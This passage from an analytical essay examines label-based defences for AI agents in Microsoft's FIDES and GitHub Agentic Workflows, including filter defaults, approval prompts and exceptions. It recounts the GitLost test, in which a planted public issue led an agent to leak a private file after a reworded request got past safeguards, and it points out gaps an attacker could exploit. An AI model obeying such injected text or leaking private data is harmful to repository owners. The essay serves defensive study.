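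The filter may also hide text the agent needs. At the default setting for public repositories, an agent that sorts bug reports does not see reports from outsiders, which may be most of its work. GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level for this job, but that still hides reports from people with no history on the project. A maintainer who wants the agent to sort every report must lower the minimum to "none", which removes only text from blocked accounts.

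The agent also gets no notice that the filter has removed anything. An agent that summarises a discussion could leave out half of it and present the result as complete. The removals appear in a log, but someone has to read the log to notice them.

Private repositories have no minimum level by default, and all their contents count as approved anyway. GitHub's tool server likewise labels everything from a private repository trusted. Both rules treat a text's location as evidence of who wrote it. If a company's software copies customer emails into a private repository as new issues, the agent will treat an attacker's email as trusted.

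### What happens when nobody adds a label

FIDES needs a default for tools that the developer forgot to label, and Microsoft's pages give two different ones. In the launch post, results from these tools count as trusted and public, and Microsoft asks developers whether a stricter rule would be better. In the June documentation, the results count as untrusted and public. Microsoft may have tightened the default in between, or one of the pages may be wrong.

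The documentation describes its default as failing closed, meaning that a forgotten label leads to too much restriction instead of too little. That is true only of integrity. If a developer connects a payroll tool and forgets to label it, FIDES treats the salaries as untrusted, so they can't trigger a sensitive action, but it also treats them as public. A tool that posts comments and accepts any public data could then publish them.

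Under a stricter default that treated unlabelled results as private, one forgotten label would stop the agent from posting publicly for the rest of the run. The developer would notice at once and probably fix it, whereas the payroll mistake raises no error, so it goes unnoticed until someone sees the salaries.

The documentation is also unclear about tools that take actions. Developers can list the tools allowed to run in an untrusted context, which suggests that unlisted tools are blocked. Yet in Microsoft's worked example, an unlisted file-reading tool runs after the context has become untrusted, so developers may be wrong to rely on the list to block all other tools.

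Some of FIDES's defaults don't work well together. It hides untrusted text from the main model but does not come with a second model to read that text. Until the developer supplies one, queries return only placeholder answers. The agent can still open the hidden text itself, but then its context becomes untrusted.

### Approval prompts and dry run

When a tool call breaks the policy, FIDES either blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Blocking is the default, and Microsoft recommends it for production. Approval is meant for testing and for agents that work alongside a user. But Microsoft's example for developers turns approval on, so anyone who copies it starts with the more lenient setting.

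The example shows how harmless work can lead to prompts. The agent handles bug reports in a repository and can read the repository's files to quote source code in its replies. The example labels every file private, while the comment tool accepts only public data. The agent therefore breaks the policy whenever it reads a file and then replies, even if the repository is public.

Labelling all the files public would remove these prompts but also let an attacker extract a file of passwords stored alongside the code. The developer would instead have to label files individually or by type. Until then, the user gets the same kind of prompt for a harmless quotation and a stolen password. The prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the violation. Microsoft admits that its approvals are coarse and that users need a better explanation of why they are asked.

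Attacks may be very rare among approval prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks for approval ten times a working day and one request in 2,000 comes from an attack. The user would see an attack about once every ten months. Because all the other requests would be harmless, a careful person could get into the habit of clicking yes.

Microsoft itself writes that putting a human in the loop "scales poorly, erodes vigilance", but gives no data, so the SIGMA trial is still useful evidence. Ordinary agent products may require approval for every file change or command, regardless of the data involved. Label checks should require approval less often because they apply only when labels conflict, but the example shows that badly chosen labels can undo much of this advantage.

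FIDES also has a dry-run mode, much like SELinux's permissive mode, that tracks labels but never blocks a call. Microsoft advises developers who are adding FIDES to an existing agent to start in this mode, study the log, and turn on enforcement "once the false-positive rate is acceptable".

Microsoft doesn't say what rate is acceptable or how long the trial should last. The setting is in the agent's configuration, so it stays until someone edits it. The log may also misrepresent how much enforcement would disrupt the work. During a dry run, the agent isn't told that a call would have failed, so it has no reason to try another way. With enforcement on, it might complete the same task without breaking the policy, or it might get stuck much earlier.

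A dry run with no attacks is also hard to interpret. Every violation in the log is a false alarm, so the developer sees the legitimate actions that enforcement would have interrupted but no attacks that it would have stopped.

GitHub similarly advises maintainers to start its filter at the approved level, review what it removed, and adjust the level if the agent needs to see more or less. The log shows the author of each removed item and the reason for its removal, so a maintainer can easily find useful text that the agent missed. However, it doesn't list harmful text that the filter let through. Shen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in access control generally, where people hear about refusals much more often than about excessive access.

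### Exceptions to GitHub's filter

A maintainer who finds the filter too strict doesn't have to lower the minimum level for everyone. GitHub lets developers name particular accounts as trusted, which raises everything those accounts write to approved. A configuration might look like this:

```
tools:
  github:
    min-integrity: approved
    trusted-users: ["contractor-7"]
    approval-labels: ["safe-for-agent"]
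```

Companies can also keep a central list of trusted accounts. GitHub adds it to each workflow's own list, so a security team can ban an attacker everywhere at once. An exemption also applies everywhere, so removing a contractor from one workflow's list has no effect if the central list still includes them. GitHub's reference doesn't mention expiry dates for entries.

Some automated accounts are trusted from the start, including GitHub's own Copilot and Dependabot, which proposes software updates. This is reasonable when a program writes its own text. But if it copies text from elsewhere, such as the release notes of an outside software package, that text is treated as trusted too.

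The second exception uses GitHub's ordinary issue labels, the coloured tags that teams use to organise their work. These are separate from the security labels, but a developer can choose a tag that raises an issue to "approved", which is endorsement in the proper sense if the tag is used carefully.

GitHub Next's example, however, includes the tag `triaged`, which often means only that someone has sorted the issue. A maintainer could apply it out of habit and endorse text they had barely read. An agent might also apply it, since Agentic Workflows can let agents add tags. GitHub's reference bases the promotion on the tag's presence and mentions no check on who added it. If there is no such check, a lenient agent that sorts strangers' bug reports could raise them to approved for a stricter agent that changes code.

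The most casual way for a maintainer to approve a comment is to react to it with a thumbs-up or a heart. A thumbs-down or a confused face lowers the comment's label and takes precedence over positive reactions. The feature is off unless the developer enables it, and by default only people whose own text counts as approved can promote anything.

People already use the thumbs-up to agree with an idea or to report the same bug. Once a developer enables the feature, a maintainer's thumbs-up also allows the agent to read the whole comment, including anything the maintainer didn't notice. GitHub's reference doesn't say whether an endorsement lapses if the author later edits the comment. If the endorsement remains valid, an attacker could post a helpful comment, wait for approval, and then change it.

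Even so, a thumbs-up is a narrower exception than lowering the minimum level, because it admits one comment and still keeps out other strangers' text. But maintainers may use it hundreds of times without thinking of it as a security decision.

A workflow may run setup commands that fetch material from GitHub before the agent starts. The filter applies the minimum level to those commands but not the list of blocked users, and a developer can turn the filter off for them. The agent's own requests still go through the full filter.

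The defences around the filter have exceptions as well. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a container that limits what the agent can reach on its host machine. Many coding agents are built to use the whole machine and break inside a strict container, so GitHub also offers a mode that gives them access to more of the host's files but keeps the network limits. Fedora made a similar compromise when it left most Linux programs unconfined.

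In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, agents normally cannot write to the repository. They propose changes, a second model checks the proposals for threats, and a separate job carries out those that pass. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so how well they work depends on how each workflow's author configures it.

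### What a new tool server needs

Few MCP servers supply labels, so Microsoft released a gateway that adds them from outside. For each tool on a new server, someone has to provide three things:

1. An output schema, which describes the structure of the tool's results so that labels can refer to particular fields.
2. A labelling function in Python, which works out the labels on the result from the labels on the input.
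3. A policy for when the tool may run, either written in a language called Rego or chosen from a built-in set.

A server with 20 tools could need up to 60 of these pieces, and an agent using five such servers could need 300. Many would be short, and the built-in policies save work. But if a server's developers change what a tool returns, someone may have to revise that tool's schema and labelling function, or the labels could end up on the wrong data.

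Microsoft's sample policy for sending a message in Teams, its workplace chat program, shows the benefit of the extra work. If the agent's context is trusted, the policy allows the message. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them are already allowed to read its contents. If some are not, it asks the user. The question identifies those people by account ID, which few users would recognise, so a finished product would need to show names.

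Agent Framework requires less from developers. A tool that fetches data needs a label on its results, and a tool that takes actions needs one or two limits. There is no separate policy language, and FIDES combines the labels. But a tool's limits can't express a rule that depends on who is in a channel today, because the developer has to choose a fixed level for the tool. A level that suits a public channel will be too strict for a private team.

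GitHub instead splits the work between two components. A guard assigns labels, and a small reference monitor compares them without interpreting them. The GitHub guard, for example, treats a collaborator's comment as approved. A new source, such as the project tracker Jira, would need its own guard, but the monitor would stay the same. This keeps the most critical part small, as the early designers of reference monitors wanted. However, a mistake in a guard can mislabel everything from its source even when the monitor works correctly.

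Microsoft suggests a shortcut that needs no new code. MCP servers can already mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to reach the outside world. The gateway could use these marks to choose a policy, such as always asking before a destructive action. It could also label results untrusted if they come from the outside world, and private if the tool requires a login.

These rules would get many ordinary cases right and some wrong. They would label forecasts from a weather service as private if the service requires a login, so the agent couldn't post them publicly. This is overclassification caused by a default rule rather than by an official's fear of punishment. The server's developer also sets the marks, so a careless or dishonest developer could mark a dangerous tool as harmless.

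### GitLost

*GitLost* (Levi, July 6, 2026) describes the most prominent public test of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which researchers at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, got a workflow to publish a file from a private repository.

The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read the organisation's other repositories and post a public comment. The researchers created an issue in a public repository. It looked like a routine request from a sales executive and included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public reply. GitHub's safeguards stopped some versions of the request, but a small change in wording got past them.

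Noma ran the test on its own repositories, and the leaked file contained only a few words of test text. The method would also have worked on a valuable file, but the test doesn't show that anyone has lost data this way.

The workflow had integrity labels. *GitLost*, a commentary on mcp.directory, a website about MCP, reproduces part of the workflow's configuration, which includes a minimum integrity level for anything the agent reads from GitHub. The software filled in that level when the workflow ran, and the published configuration doesn't show it. GitHub's documentation from May gives "approved" as the default for public repositories, which should have kept the agent from reading a stranger's issue.

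There are several possible reasons the text reached the agent anyway. The minimum may have been lower in this workflow. The account that posted the issue may have counted as approved, since Noma owned the repository. Or the text may have arrived with the event that started the workflow. GitHub describes the filter as checking the results of tool calls, and its security documentation describes a separate cleaning step for event text that handles things like links and formatting. The configuration alone can't show which explanation is right.

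The agent's permissions were too broad. By default, GitHub lets the agent's tools read the current repository and public ones. Reading other private repositories requires additional authentication, which Noma had set up. Several developers objected that the researchers had created the danger themselves, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also treats the workflow as misconfigured.

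*GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos* quotes Levi's explanation that the agent had access to private repositories while taking input from the public. Organisations have legitimate reasons to let an agent read several repositories, for example when a bug in one project comes from code in another. mcp.directory suspects that many have granted this access without auditing it, but gives no count.

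Confidentiality labels exist so that an agent can have broad permission to read without permission to publish everything it reads. GitHub was already labelling data from private repositories and tracking where it went, but it did not yet block anything based on those labels. GitHub Next states that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. In GitLost, the agent's broad permissions therefore gave it access to data it could leak, and the confidentiality labels were not enforced to stop it.

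The other checks were poor substitutes. The rule on output limited the agent to posting a comment but accepted any text in it. The second model looks for leaked passwords, harmful code and policy breaches, but an ordinary text file doesn't resemble a password. The attacker's wording could also affect the model's output, while a label check would give the same result whatever the wording.

GitHub Next has published the rule that would apply if the company enforced these labels. An agent may write only to a place that carries all of the agent's own secrecy tags. An agent that can read the private repository `testlocal` has that repository's tag, and a public comment has none:

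{testlocal} ⊄ ∅.

The monitor would therefore have blocked the comment. Microsoft described the same protection against an earlier attack, in which researchers used a public issue to make a coding assistant leak data from a private repository. Microsoft's version blocks a public post once the context is both untrusted and private.

GitHub did not answer questions about GitLost from The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had also not added a note Noma proposed for the documentation, warning teams about sharing credentials between repositories. According to coverage cited by Rojas, the October release included isolated environments called enclaves, which are meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Rojas doesn't say whether enclaves enforce the secrecy labels.

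Enforcing the published rule would prevent an agent with permission to read `testlocal` from ever posting a public comment, even in a run where it hadn't opened a private file. This is because GitHub's scheme requires an agent to have a repository's tag before it can read anything there. A floating label would restrict the agent only after it had read something private, but GitHub would then have to deal with label creep. With fixed labels, an organisation that wanted help with both public questions and private code would need two agents, or a trusted program to decide which comments could go out.
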